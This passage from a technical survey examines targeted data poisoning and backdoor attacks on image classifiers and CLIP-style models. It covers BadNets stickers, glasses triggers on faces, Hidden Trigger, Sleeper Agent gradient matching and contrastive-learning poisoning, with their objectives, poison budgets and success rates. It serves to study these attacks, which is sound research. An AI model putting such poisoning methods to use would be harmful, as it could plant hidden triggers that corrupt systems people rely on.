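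Attacks work better on a group of similar targets, even when the attacker knows every target. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient matching gets much weaker as the number of randomly chosen targets grows. Jagielski and colleagues tested the same attack on 30 targets at a time, with a 1% poisoning budget. On average, it flipped 7.2% of the targets when they were random images of one class and 13.4% when they came from one cluster. The best of the 24 attacks on clusters flipped 95.1%, so a few clusters were very vulnerable but most were resistant.

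### One object from new angles

Photographs of a single object are much more alike than a cluster of different faces or animals, and they are the obvious target for an attacker who wants a camera to misclassify that object. Cinà and colleagues criticise the research on single images for ignoring this case. Researchers optimised feature collision and gradient matching for a test image and tested them on that same image, so the attacks may fail on a new picture taken in different light or from another angle. Feature collision had already mostly failed even on a mirror image of its target.

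Aghakhani and colleagues tested this problem and a possible remedy with the Multi-View Car dataset, which has photographs of 20 cars taken every three or four degrees around a full circle. Bullseye Polytope normally brings the average of the poison images' features close to the features of one target. In the multi-view form, the attacker replaces the target's features with an average over N photographs of the same car:

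minimise ‖(f(t₁) + … + f(t_N))/N − (f(p₁) + … + f(p_k))/k‖²,

scaled and summed over the surrogates as before. The number of poison images stays at five.

The guarantee for this version is weaker than for a single target. If the N views and the poison images have the same average features, a linear classifier gives both groups the same average score, but individual views can still have negative scores when that average is positive. For example, two views with scores of 1.4 and −0.2 average 0.6, but the model gives only the first one the attacker's label. The method therefore depends on the views having similar features.

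Aghakhani and colleagues used the 14 cars that their clean models classified correctly more than 90% of the time, and tried to make the victims' models label them as frogs. The known views were evenly spaced around each car, and they tested the attack on all the other views. When the victim trained only the last layer, using several views instead of one raised the success rate on unseen photographs by more than 16 percentage points, from roughly a third to 49.56%. When the victim retrained every layer, the gain was 12 percentage points. The attack did weaken on new images, as Cinà and colleagues said, but it still worked on some of them.

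Gradient matching, which also works on networks trained from scratch, depends more on the exact view. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker one photograph of a car and tested the poisoned model on photographs taken from all around the car. The attack worked mainly on views close to the one in the attacker's photograph.

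Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker ten photographs of each car from different angles and tested on the rest, about 90 per car. The attacker could poison up to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, changing each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps. Gradient matching's original objective succeeded on 82.4% of the unseen photographs when the victim was a ResNet-18. It did worse on other networks, and they looked for an objective that would generalise better.

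Let g be the average gradient of the poison images with their correct labels, and h the average gradient of the known target photographs with the attacker's label. The original objective, 1 − cos(g, h), compares only their directions. Chen and colleagues multiplied it by the squared distance between the gradients:

minimise ‖g − h‖² · (1 − cos(g, h)).

Their reason is that a model already fits correctly labelled images fairly well, so the gradients of those images tend to be short. A poison gradient can therefore point in the right direction but be too short to overcome the effect of the clean data. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a small training step, a longer poison gradient helps the attack on every photograph whose own gradient is close enough to h. If the longer and shorter poison gradients point in the same direction, at an angle φ to h, "close enough" means less than ‖h‖ cos φ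 away from h. A smaller φ therefore allows the photographs' gradients to differ more from their average, h.

The table compares three objectives on photographs the attacker had not used. In the bird tests, the target was a species from a separate collection of bird photographs, and the attacker knew 20 images of that species. The surrogate always had the same design as the victim model.

| Target and victim | Direction only | Distance only | Product of both |
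|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, small convolutional network | 30% | 75% | 76% |
| Cars, VGG11 | 75% | 77% | 84% |
| Cars, ResNet-18 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| Cars, MobileNet-V2 | 67% | 68% | 82% |
| Cars, ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes | 48% | 17% | 56% |
| Bird species, small convolutional network | 14% | 48% | 51% |
| Bird species, ResNet-18 | 60% | 66% | 71% |

On CIFAR-10 cars, the product raised the average success rate from 64% to 83%. The poison barely changed clean accuracy, which for ResNet-18 fell from 92.15% to 91.99%. Birds were harder to attack than cars, as one would expect of a group that contains many different animals. The results also show that an attacker can poison a subpopulation with clean-label images, provided its members look fairly similar.

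The theory doesn't explain everything in the table. Distance alone did very badly on ImageNet, and also did badly on the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, where each attack has one known target image. On that benchmark, distance alone succeeded 19% of the time against ResNet-18, compared with 45% for direction alone and 52% for the product.

Digital edits apparently can't substitute for real photographs of the target. When Chen and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the known target photographs while making the poison, the attack succeeded less often on unseen views. They suspect that this directed some of the poison's effect toward variations that never occur in real photographs.

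Changing the light and background made the task harder. Chen and colleagues photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard from different angles in two scenes. For each object, the attacker received ten photographs from each scene, and the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the remaining photographs. These came from the same two scenes, so the test doesn't show whether the attack would work in a third. The car tests have a similar limit. If the ten known views were evenly spaced, every test view was within about 18 degrees of a known one.

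The success rate also depended heavily on the surrogate's design. In the car task, poison made with VGG11 succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18, 74% against MobileNet-V2 and 61% against LeViT-384, whose design is quite different. Poison made with ResNet-18, the usual choice in this research, succeeded only 41% of the time against MobileNet-V2, 17% against VGG11 and 10% against LeViT-384.

An attack's success on one test image seems to be weak evidence that it will work on other images of the same object. This is more a weakness of the tests than a protection for the victim, because an attacker who can photograph the object ten times can overcome much of the difficulty with new views.

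### A whole class, and the cost to clean accuracy

As T grows, it becomes harder to keep the model's clean accuracy. Part of this is arithmetic. If T makes up a share w of ordinary inputs, then

fall in overall accuracy = w · (target damage) + (1 − w) · (collateral damage).

One image in a test set of 10,000 can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, while a group that makes up 1% of the data can lower it by one point. If T is one of ten equally common classes, an attack that makes the model fail on all of T lowers accuracy by ten points even if it harms nothing else. The attacker can then preserve accuracy only on inputs outside T, and a victim who checks each class separately will see the damage.

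The attacker also needs more poison, because a large T usually has many clean, correctly labelled members in the training data. More poison puts more inputs outside T at risk, particularly those that resemble members of T.

In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) attacked whole classes. The victim had already trained the network on clean data and was retraining it on a partly poisoned set. In one CIFAR-10 test, T was every truck image, the attacker's label was "airplane", and half of the retraining images were poison. Zhao and Lao also made networks give nearly every input the same label, which is indiscriminate by the definition used here.

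They first tried flipping labels. Relabelling only the poison images of trucks lowered accuracy on trucks by just 8.0 percentage points. Relabelling poison images from every class lowered it by 18.4 points, but accuracy on deer fell by 32.7 points, and accuracy on several other classes also fell sharply.

Their own method uses nine tenths of the poison to protect the other classes. The attacker takes the same number of images from each class. He alters the truck images to raise the network's score for "truck" and lower its score for "airplane", then labels them "airplane". The idea is that the network must change more to learn the wrong label when an image has strong truck features and hardly any airplane features. He alters the images from the other nine classes so that the network recognises their true class more strongly, and keeps their correct labels.

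With this method, accuracy on trucks fell by 51.1 points. The largest fall in any other class was 5.3 points, for deer, and accuracy on airplanes rose by 7.1 points, probably because the network assigned that label more often. Overall accuracy fell by about 5.5 points, nearly all of it from errors on trucks. On ImageNet, where Zhao and Lao added 100 poison images to 1,000 clean ones, accuracy on the chosen class fell by 62 points, but it was harder to preserve accuracy on the other classes. They suggest that with so many classes, it is difficult to change one class's features without affecting features it shares with others.

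## Inputs carrying a trigger: BadNets and whether backdoors are targeted poisoning

An attack on every truck image lowers overall accuracy because a tenth of ordinary inputs are trucks. An attacker can avoid this drop by choosing a target set that contains many inputs but hardly any ordinary ones. If T is every stop sign with a certain sticker on it, the share w of ordinary inputs that belong to T is close to zero, so the model can fail on all of T with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The sticker is called a trigger, and the attack is called a backdoor attack.

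### Stickers on stop signs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies a user who pays an outside firm to train a network and then checks its accuracy on held-out data. The user fixes the network's design, so a malicious firm has to fit the trigger detector into the weights of the ordinary network. If the firm could choose the design, it could easily pass the check by training one network to classify signs and another to detect the trigger, then adding a final layer that lets the second network's output override the first's.

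Gu and colleagues did this mainly by poisoning the training data:

1. Pick some training images at random.
2. Paste the trigger onto a copy of each.
3. Give the copies the attacker's label and add them to the training set.
4. Train the network on everything.

The training set then contains plain stop signs labelled "stop" and stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". Only the sticker reliably separates them, so the network has to use it to fit both. If no clean image has the sticker, none contradicts what the network learns about it. The poison in the earlier linear example put its weight on the unused feature s for the same reason.

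The first tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network with an error rate of 0.5%. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read the first digit as the second whenever the pixel was lit. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered test images failed to get the attacker's label. In another version, the network was trained to read every triggered digit as the next digit up, and it failed on 0.56% of them. Gu and colleagues describe the attack as succeeding "even if" triggered images make up only 10% of the training set, which is a large share by the standards of later work.

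BadNets then used a collection of 8,612 photographs to poison a traffic-sign detector that sorted signs into three broad classes. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note. The table shows the results of training the network to classify stop signs with these stickers as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Clean stop signs correct | Clean speed limits correct | Clean warning signs correct | Average clean accuracy | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
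|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changed with the yellow square and flower triggers. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell with every trigger, by 12 points with the bomb. A user who checked each class separately might well have rejected that network.

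A sticker also hides part of the sign, which could cause mistakes without any poisoning. Gu and colleagues measured this in another attack, which aimed to give every stickered sign a random wrong label. A clean network classified 82.0% of the stickered signs correctly and the poisoned network 1.3%, so the poison caused most of the errors. They also photographed a stop sign with a real yellow Post-it note on it. The poisoned network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

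The networks appear to have learned trigger detectors. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer seemed to respond specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not change the other neurons' activity.

This detector partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network's later layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 61.6% of stickered Swedish signs correctly, compared with 70.2% for a network built from a clean original. When they multiplied the trigger neurons' input weights by 20 before retraining, accuracy on stickered signs fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs fell from 74.9% to 68.3%. The 25-point drop in the paper's abstract appears only after this edit, which changes the weights directly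 and so is not data poisoning.

### Glasses on faces

The attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) has much less power. He can slip a few images into the training set of a face recognition system, perhaps because he works for the team that collects them. He knows neither the other images nor the network. He wants the system to mistake him for someone else, such as a colleague who may enter a restricted area. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who attacked photographs of cars.)

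Their definition starts with a "key" k and a function Σ that turns the key into a set of inputs, Σ(k). The attacker wants the model to give his chosen label to members of Σ(k) with high probability, and to keep its accuracy on everything else. So Σ(k) is the target set, in this report's terms.

The key can be a whole photograph, in which case Σ(k) consists of copies of the photograph with random noise of up to 5 brightness steps per pixel. The attacker adds five such copies to the training set under another person's name. In ten trials with different photographs, the attack succeeded every time on the original photograph and on 20 new noisy copies of it. The attacker adds no trigger to any image, so this is the crude single-image attack of adding the target to the training data with the wrong label.

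The key can also be a pattern, so that Σ(k) contains any face that carries it. Chen and colleagues tried blending an image into the whole photograph,

blended image = α · pattern + (1 − α) · face,

and pasting a pair of glasses onto the face. They also combined the two, adding faint glasses to the training images and solid ones to the test images. The training set had about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, and the clean network's accuracy was 97.83%. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the attacker's label with a confidence above 85%. The table shows results for a network trained from scratch.

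| Key | Strength in training | Strength at test time | Poison images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | full | full | 5 | 100% |
| Hello Kitty cartoon, blended | 2% | 20% | 115 | 83.0% |
| Random pattern, blended | 20% | 20% | 115 | 53.7% |
| Random pattern, blended | 20% | 50% | 115 | 97.4% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 20% | full | 57 | over 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium | 20% | full | 115 | 22.1% |
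| Black-framed glasses, large | 20% | full | 57 | 7.25% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in all these tests. When Chen and colleagues used a different key at test time, such as another pair of glasses, the attack never worked.

All the poison images have the same label, so they make up a much larger share of the images with that label than of the full 600,000. An average person in the collection has about 470 images, so 57 poison images would be about 11% of those with the attacker's label. The training program also drew the same number of images of each person in every pass through the data, so the size of the whole collection probably mattered less than it seems.

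Real glasses were less reliable than digital ones. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, once in sunglasses and once in reading glasses, using the same two pairs for everyone. They tested the attack on each friend, using the other four friends' photographs and digitally edited images as poison. With the sunglasses and 40 poison images, the attack worked on every photograph of two friends. For the other three, it still failed on some photographs with 200 poison images. The reading glasses were harder to use, although with 80 poison images the attack worked from at least one angle for every friend.

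### The same objective with different target examples

Cinà and colleagues write the objectives of targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks almost identically. For targeted poisoning the attacker should

minimise L(V, θ(P)) + L(V_t, θ(P)),

and for a backdoor he should

minimise L(V, θ(P)) + L(V_t with the trigger added, θ(P)).

As before, V holds ordinary validation examples and V_t holds target examples with the attacker's label. The only change is that the target examples now carry the trigger.

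The reduction can be made exact for a fixed trigger. Let A(x) be the input x with the trigger added. The backdoor attacker wants to

choose P to minimise E[ℓ(θ(P); A(x), a)],

where x is a random input from the classes he wants to attack and a is his label. An attacker who targets a group minimises E[ℓ(θ(P); z, a)], where z is a random member of the group. If the group is the set of all inputs A(x), weighted by how often each x occurs, these are the same expression. Any poison set that is best for one problem is therefore best for the other. A term for clean accuracy and limits on P carry over unchanged.

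Gu and colleagues' definition already has this form. They use a function that is 1 if an input carries the trigger and 0 otherwise, just as Jagielski and colleagues use one to mark the members of a subpopulation. The reduction also covers Chen and colleagues' single-photograph attack, where A ignores x and always returns the same photograph, so T has one member.

Cinà and colleagues go on to combine everything in one formula,

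maximise α · L(V, θ(P)) − β · L(V_t with the trigger added, θ(P)),

where the trigger is zero for targeted poisoning. Setting α = −1 and β = 1 gives back the two objectives above. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker accepts any errors. (The survey assigns β = −1 to attackers who want a particular label and β = 1 to those who accept any error. With the labels used here, these should be the other way round.)

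Neither of the 2017 attacks required solving the bilevel problem. Their poison consists of examples from T, or fainter versions of them, with the attacker's label. The victim therefore reduces the attacker's loss by fitting the training set, whatever network the victim uses. This helps explain how Chen and colleagues could succeed without knowing the network or the data. The drawback is that the labels are wrong. Koh and colleagues count these attacks as clean-label if the trigger is inconspicuous enough, but someone checking the data would still see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, or one person's face under another's name.

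### How researchers classify backdoors

Koh and colleagues write that "a backdoor attack is a targeted attack", and define targeted attacks as those that aim at specific test examples or small subpopulations. The set of images that could carry the sticker is large, but triggered images are a tiny share of what the model normally receives. Chen and colleagues also call their attack targeted, because it produces a chosen label without harming overall performance. Gu and colleagues use "targeted" to mean only that the attacker chooses the label, so in their terms, their backdoor that gives stickered signs random wrong labels is untargeted.

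Cinà and colleagues keep indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning as separate categories despite the shared formula. Their definition of targeted poisoning requires clean target inputs, which excludes triggers. However, in their table of attacks, they mark backdoors as "sample-specific", a term they elsewhere equate with "targeted". The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* also lists three separate goals, although it classes both targeted and backdoor attacks as attacks on integrity.

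Other researchers emphasise what the attacker does at test time. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that backdoor attackers alter the input, and that the attack must work on any image with the trigger, not just one. They call attacks on single images "triggerless" and treat both types as means of targeted misclassification. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) sort attacks by what the attacker tampers with, which puts backdoors among attacks on both training and testing.

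Xu and colleagues leave backdoors out of their study of easy and hard targets because, they say, the difficulty of a backdoor "largely depends on the choice of trigger" and not on the target image. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) calls backdoors "more ambitious" than targeted poisoning because every input with the trigger has to fail. This makes T larger, but it does not necessarily make the attack harder. In the linear example, the same ten poison points worked whether T was one input or every input with the trigger.

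### What the shared objective leaves out

The reduction seems right but incomplete. For any fixed trigger, a backdoor planted by poisoning is targeted poisoning whose target set is all inputs carrying the trigger. But the objective covers only what the attacker wants from the trained model, not what he must do to use the model's mistake or how he came to have that target set.

A backdoor works only if someone adds the trigger to the input, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. A company that wants to block a rival's bid can't use a backdoor unless it can change the rival's email, while the focused attack on SpamBayes needs no access to the email. But a backdoor attacker doesn't need to know in advance which input he will attack. He can choose a particular sign years after the poisoning.

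The targeted objective takes T as given and varies only P, while a backdoor attacker can also vary T by choosing the trigger. This choice made a large difference in the experiments on faces, where 57 poison images gave a success rate of over 90% with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger and 7.25% with another pair of glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

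The best trigger also depends on the network being attacked. Chen and colleagues attacked VGG-Face, a network whose earlier layers had already been trained on clean faces. They needed 11 poison images to reach a 99.86% success rate with the random pattern, but 1,154 to reach 92.7% with the Hello Kitty cartoon, at slightly different settings. An attacker who doesn't know the network can't be sure which pattern it will learn easily.

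He can even change T after the victim has trained the model, which an attacker whose target is someone else's photograph cannot do. In the table above, the two rows for the random pattern use the same poison and differ only in the strength of the pattern at test time. Raising it from 20% to 50% increased the success rate from 53.7% to 97.4%.

These results support Xu and colleagues' decision to study backdoors separately. The input also affects whether a backdoor works, at least with physical triggers, since the real sunglasses worked on every photograph of some people but not of others. Other attackers can also pick an easy target, but they have to choose from existing inputs, while a backdoor attacker can invent a feature that no clean input has.

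A backdoor must also work on inputs that the attacker didn't have when he made the poison. An attack on one exact image doesn't have this requirement, but other targeted attacks do, such as those on subpopulations or on new views of a car. Backdoors are especially hard to separate from these attacks when the trigger is an ordinary object. If the trigger is a model of sunglasses, the people who wear that model are a subpopulation, and the system may misidentify them even if they have never heard of the attack.

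The poisoned model can also fail on inputs outside T. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, describe how someone who has the classifier, but not the trigger or the training data, can find other triggers that work. The method computes changes to images that fool a smoothed version of the classifier. A person then picks out colours or pieces of the altered images and uses them as triggers. Chen and colleagues got a success rate of zero with wrong keys, but they chose those keys without searching for ones that would work. Their result shows that a random pair of glasses is unlikely to activate the backdoor, but it doesn't show that only the attacker can activate it.

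Finally, the reduction covers only backdoors planted by poisoning. The malicious firm in *BadNets* can also change the training settings or write the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues used some of this freedom when they adjusted the step size and batch size in some of the digit experiments so that training would converge, and when they amplified the trigger neurons in the Swedish test. An attacker who sets the weights directly needs no poison set, so the idea of a poison budget doesn't apply.

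### Why networks learn triggers so readily

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) attributes the success of both kinds of attack to the flexibility of deep networks, which can "gerrymander" the decision boundary around particular images. This describes an attack on one photograph well, but it is less convincing for a trigger, which works on thousands of images the network has never seen. The network must have learned something general about the trigger, and the trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues found are evidence that it had. Chen and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the poison images and the triggered test images come from the same source, so a network that fits the poison images should generalise to the test images as it does with any other data.

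Neither explanation says how much poison is necessary. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated this for a model simple enough to solve exactly. Clean inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of the examples in one class, moves them all a fixed distance in the trigger direction, and gives them the label of the other class. Let h be the size of this move relative to the normal variation of the data in that direction. The model is

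f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and it predicts the class from the sign of f(x). Training minimises the squared error. With β = 0 the model is linear. Otherwise it has one extra feature, the square of the input's position along the direction u, which can serve as a trigger detector.

In the linear model, the weight in the trigger direction is roughly proportional to πh, because poisoning moves a share π of the training examples by h. The trigger also moves a test input by h, so the input's score changes by an amount proportional to πh². To keep the same success rate with a smaller π, the attacker has to increase h enough to keep πh² constant.

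With the extra feature, the poisoned examples stand out by about h² instead of h, so training makes β proportional to πh². The squared feature of a triggered test input is also about h², so the detector changes its score by an amount proportional to πh⁴. The attacker now only has to keep πh⁴ constant.

Doubling the strength of the trigger thus cuts the necessary poison to a quarter in the linear model and to a sixteenth in the model with the detector. An attacker who can insert only a hundredth as much poison needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the model with the detector. The linear law also holds approximately in the earlier example with two features, where the attacker needed ten points with s = 1 but only one with s = 4, because the number of points times s² had to exceed about 10.

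For small π and a strong trigger that is unrelated to the difference between the classes, Seddik and Seddik derive these attack success rates:

linear model: Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πh²/(πh² + 2)),

with the detector: Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πh⁴/(πh⁴ + 4)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and S measures how far apart the two classes are. Clean accuracy is Φ(S). If S is 1.5, clean accuracy is 93%. To reach a success rate of 90% with π = 1%, the attacker needs h to be about 25 in the linear model and 6 with the detector. With π = 0.01%, the attacker needs about 251 and 19. The success rate in both models levels off at about 98.5% no matter how strong the trigger is, because some inputs lie too far on the correct side.

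The same physical change gives a larger h in a direction where ordinary inputs vary little. This agrees with the linear example, where the attacker did best with a feature that clean data never use. (The paper's text has this backwards. It describes triggers as cheaper in directions where the data already vary a lot, but its own formula for h, which divides by that variation, implies the opposite.)

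Seddik and Seddik also prove that the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to π² when π is small, and conclude that a defender has no "first-order signature" to detect. But their proof works because the poison shifts the scores of the two classes by opposite amounts, so the gain in one cancels the loss in the other. Accuracy on each class can still change in proportion to π. Similarly, in the traffic-sign results, the network backdoored with the flower trigger had slightly higher average accuracy than the clean network, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 3.6 points lower.

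The experiments agree with the predicted laws, but most are less realistic than they sound. Seddik and Seddik measured the averages and variation of images from MNIST and two other collections, then trained the model on 10,000 artificial points drawn from normal distributions with the same statistics. At one trigger strength and π = 1%, the success rate on the MNIST version was 97% with the detector and 15% without it. They also trained a neural network with its features nearly frozen, and again with them free to change. The second version was vulnerable to weaker triggers at every level of poisoning they tried.

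The theory assumes that the detector points in the best direction for finding the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let the model learn the direction, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They also calculate that a partly aligned detector still gives the attacker an advantage if the alignment is not too weak. The results therefore don't depend on a perfect detector, but they come from a single neuron and may not carry over in detail to large networks.

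For a fixed trigger, both of Seddik and Seddik's laws require a fixed share of poison, so the number of poisoned examples should grow in proportion to the data. Their result therefore doesn't quite explain why backdooring a language model takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, however large the training set, though they present it as a possible reason. The linear example did give a constant number when the victim minimised the sum of the errors with a fixed penalty, but no clean input in that example varied in the trigger direction. In Seddik and Seddik's setting, the clean data vary in every direction, and each additional clean example makes the trigger a little harder to learn.

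## The same method aimed at one image and at a trigger

If a backdoor attack is targeted poisoning with a different target set, then a method designed for one image should also work for planting a backdoor. The attacker would only have to replace the target image with images that carry the trigger. But Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) wrote in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that researchers had developed clean-label attacks only for specific test inputs, and that these attacks "cannot be directly applied in the backdoor setting". They gave no reason, but their experiments suggest one.

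### Why a trigger with the right label teaches the network little

The poisoned images in *BadNets* carry both the trigger and a wrong label. Turner and colleagues repeated that attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 such images among 50,000 were enough. They then added the trigger to images already in the attacker's target class and left the labels unchanged. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class (1,250 images), the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

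The network can already recognise a bird without the trigger, so training puts little weight on the trigger. The same thing happens in the earlier linear example if the poison points have u = 1, s = 1 and the correct label +1. The feature u alone gives them a score of about 0.99, which leaves almost no error for the trigger's weight w2 to correct. However many of these points the attacker adds, w2 stays below 0.01, but the attack requires it to be nearly 1.

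Turner and colleagues therefore made the poison images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. Their more effective method changes each image to raise the loss of a separately trained network, while keeping the image recognisable to people. With 75 of these images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half the classes. The poisoned networks had a low loss on the poison images but a high loss on the same images without the trigger, so they were relying on the trigger.

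A fainter trigger required about 300 images. As in the experiments with glasses, the attacker could use a stronger version at test time. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one almost always worked. Random crops and flips during training made a trigger in one corner nearly useless, but copying it into all four corners solved the problem.

This attack gets around the difficulty without using any of the single-image methods. Two later attacks do use them.

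### Feature collision with triggered images

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, adapted the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues. To make a network classify fish with a certain patch as dogs, the attacker starts from a photograph of a dog and looks for an image z that will

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel more than 16 brightness steps from the original.

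Here s̃, a photograph of a fish with the patch pasted on, replaces the single target image, and a hard limit replaces the penalty on visible changes. The poison image looks like a dog, is labeled "dog" and does not contain the patch, so the attacker can keep the trigger secret until he uses it.

A poison image made this way might work only for one photograph with the patch in one place. To cover the whole target set, the attacker makes many poison images together, repeating three steps:

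1. Draw as many random fish as there are poison images and paste the patch on each at a random position.
2. Pair each poison image with a patched fish that is close to it in feature space, using each fish once.
3. Change the poison images slightly to reduce the distances, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit.

Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. The victim trained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network, on 800 clean images of each class and 100 poison images. The patch covered less than 2% of the image. A clean model classified 98.7% of patched images correctly, while the poisoned model classified only 43.7% correctly. Accuracy on images without the patch fell by about one percentage point. Hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective. With 50 to 400 poison images, the results were within about five percentage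 points of those for mislabelled images with a visible patch.

Covering a whole set of images took more poison images. In the dog-and-fish test of Shafahi and colleagues, a single poison image was enough for each target. Here, 100 poison images among 1,700 flipped about 56% of the patched images. The extractors and classes differ, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful, but it makes sense that a set would require more. One poison image can match one target almost exactly, while patched images are spread out in feature space and the attacker has not seen the ones he will use.

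A test with 20 classes shows the effect of a larger T more directly. The attack succeeded 69.3% of the time when the patch had to work on one chosen class, and 30.7% when it had to work on all the others. Saha and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of the images.

Like feature collision, the attack depends on a fixed feature extractor. In a version that used features from an earlier layer, retraining three layers instead of one raised accuracy on patched images from 50.4% to 64.6%.

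### Gradient matching with triggered images

For networks trained from scratch, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, made the same substitution in gradient matching. As before, A(x) is the image x with the trigger added, and a is the attacker's label. The attacker wants to minimise the average of ℓ(θ; A(x), a) over all images x of one class, called the source class. He estimates its gradient from K training images of that class:

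h = (1/K) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ; A(x), a).

The attacker then alters the poison images so that their gradient points in the same direction as h. The original attack is the case with one image and no trigger. As in the Hidden Trigger attack, the poison images normally come from the class the attacker wants the model to output, and they do not contain the trigger.

This basic version worked on only about a third of triggered images, so Souri and colleagues made two additions.

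The attacker chooses which images to poison. He takes those whose loss has the largest gradient in the surrogate model, because they have the most influence on training. (The objective that Chen and colleagues later used for photographs of cars also counteracts short poison gradients.)

The attacker also retrains the surrogate. In the basic attack, the surrogate has seen only clean data, while the victim will train on the poison, so the two networks respond to the poison differently. Souri and colleagues adjusted the images over 250 steps, stopping four times to retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned dataset and then continuing with its new parameters. Retraining eight times instead of four hardly improved the results.

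The table shows how much each part contributes on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered 500 images (1%) by at most 16 steps per pixel, and the victim model was a ResNet-18.

| Version of the attack | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| Trigger always in the same corner | 19% |
| Trigger at random positions | 34% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59% |
| Random positions and choice of images | 63% |
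| Random positions and both additions | 85% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. With both additions, the success rate was 25% for 50 poison images, 50% for 100 and 72% for 250. The success rate also depended on the pair of classes. Souri and colleagues report success above 95% in most trials, so an average of 85% must include some much less successful ones. They suggest that a large object can dominate the image even when the trigger is present.

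The attack was weaker against networks of another design. Poison made with one ResNet-18 worked on 29% of triggered images against MobileNet-V2 and 32% against VGG11. Using surrogates of two other designs raised these figures to 42% and 55%, even without retraining.

How well does Turner and colleagues' remark hold up? The single-image objectives do apply to backdoors once the attacker averages over triggered images, and the poison can stay clean-label. But putting the average into gradient matching and changing nothing else gave a rather poor attack, so "directly" was a fair qualification. Souri and colleagues also tested the two earlier clean-label backdoors on networks trained from scratch, with the same budget and pixel limit. Averaged over three network designs, the Hidden Trigger attack succeeded 4.1% of the time, Turner and colleagues' attack 3.7% and Sleeper Agent 80.5%. (To satisfy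 the limit, they had to make Turner and colleagues' trigger fainter than in the original attack.)

### Three poison images or three hundred

The number of poisoned examples used to target one image differs most from the number used for a trigger when the attacker can also choose false captions. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models of the same type as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. These models have two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one that does the same for a caption. Training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and pushes apart those of mismatched images and captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the one whose embedding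 is closest to the photograph's.

To attack one photograph, the attacker adds copies of it to the training data with captions about something else, such as basketball. The captions have to vary, because training could fit a single repeated caption by moving its embedding towards the photograph's and leaving the photograph's where it was. With many different captions, moving the photograph's embedding is easier. To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis instead paired the captions with different images that all carried a small checkerboard patch.

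They used a dataset of three million captioned images. Three poison images made the model give the target photograph the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. For the backdoor, they report a 50% success rate with about 300 poison images.

The hundredfold difference is only a rough comparison, because the success rates and the tasks both differ. The model only has to memorise the single photograph, which is in its training data, whereas the backdoor has to work on photographs the model has never seen. The face recognition experiments had shown the same pattern, with far less poison needed to target one photograph than to make a pair of glasses work as a trigger.

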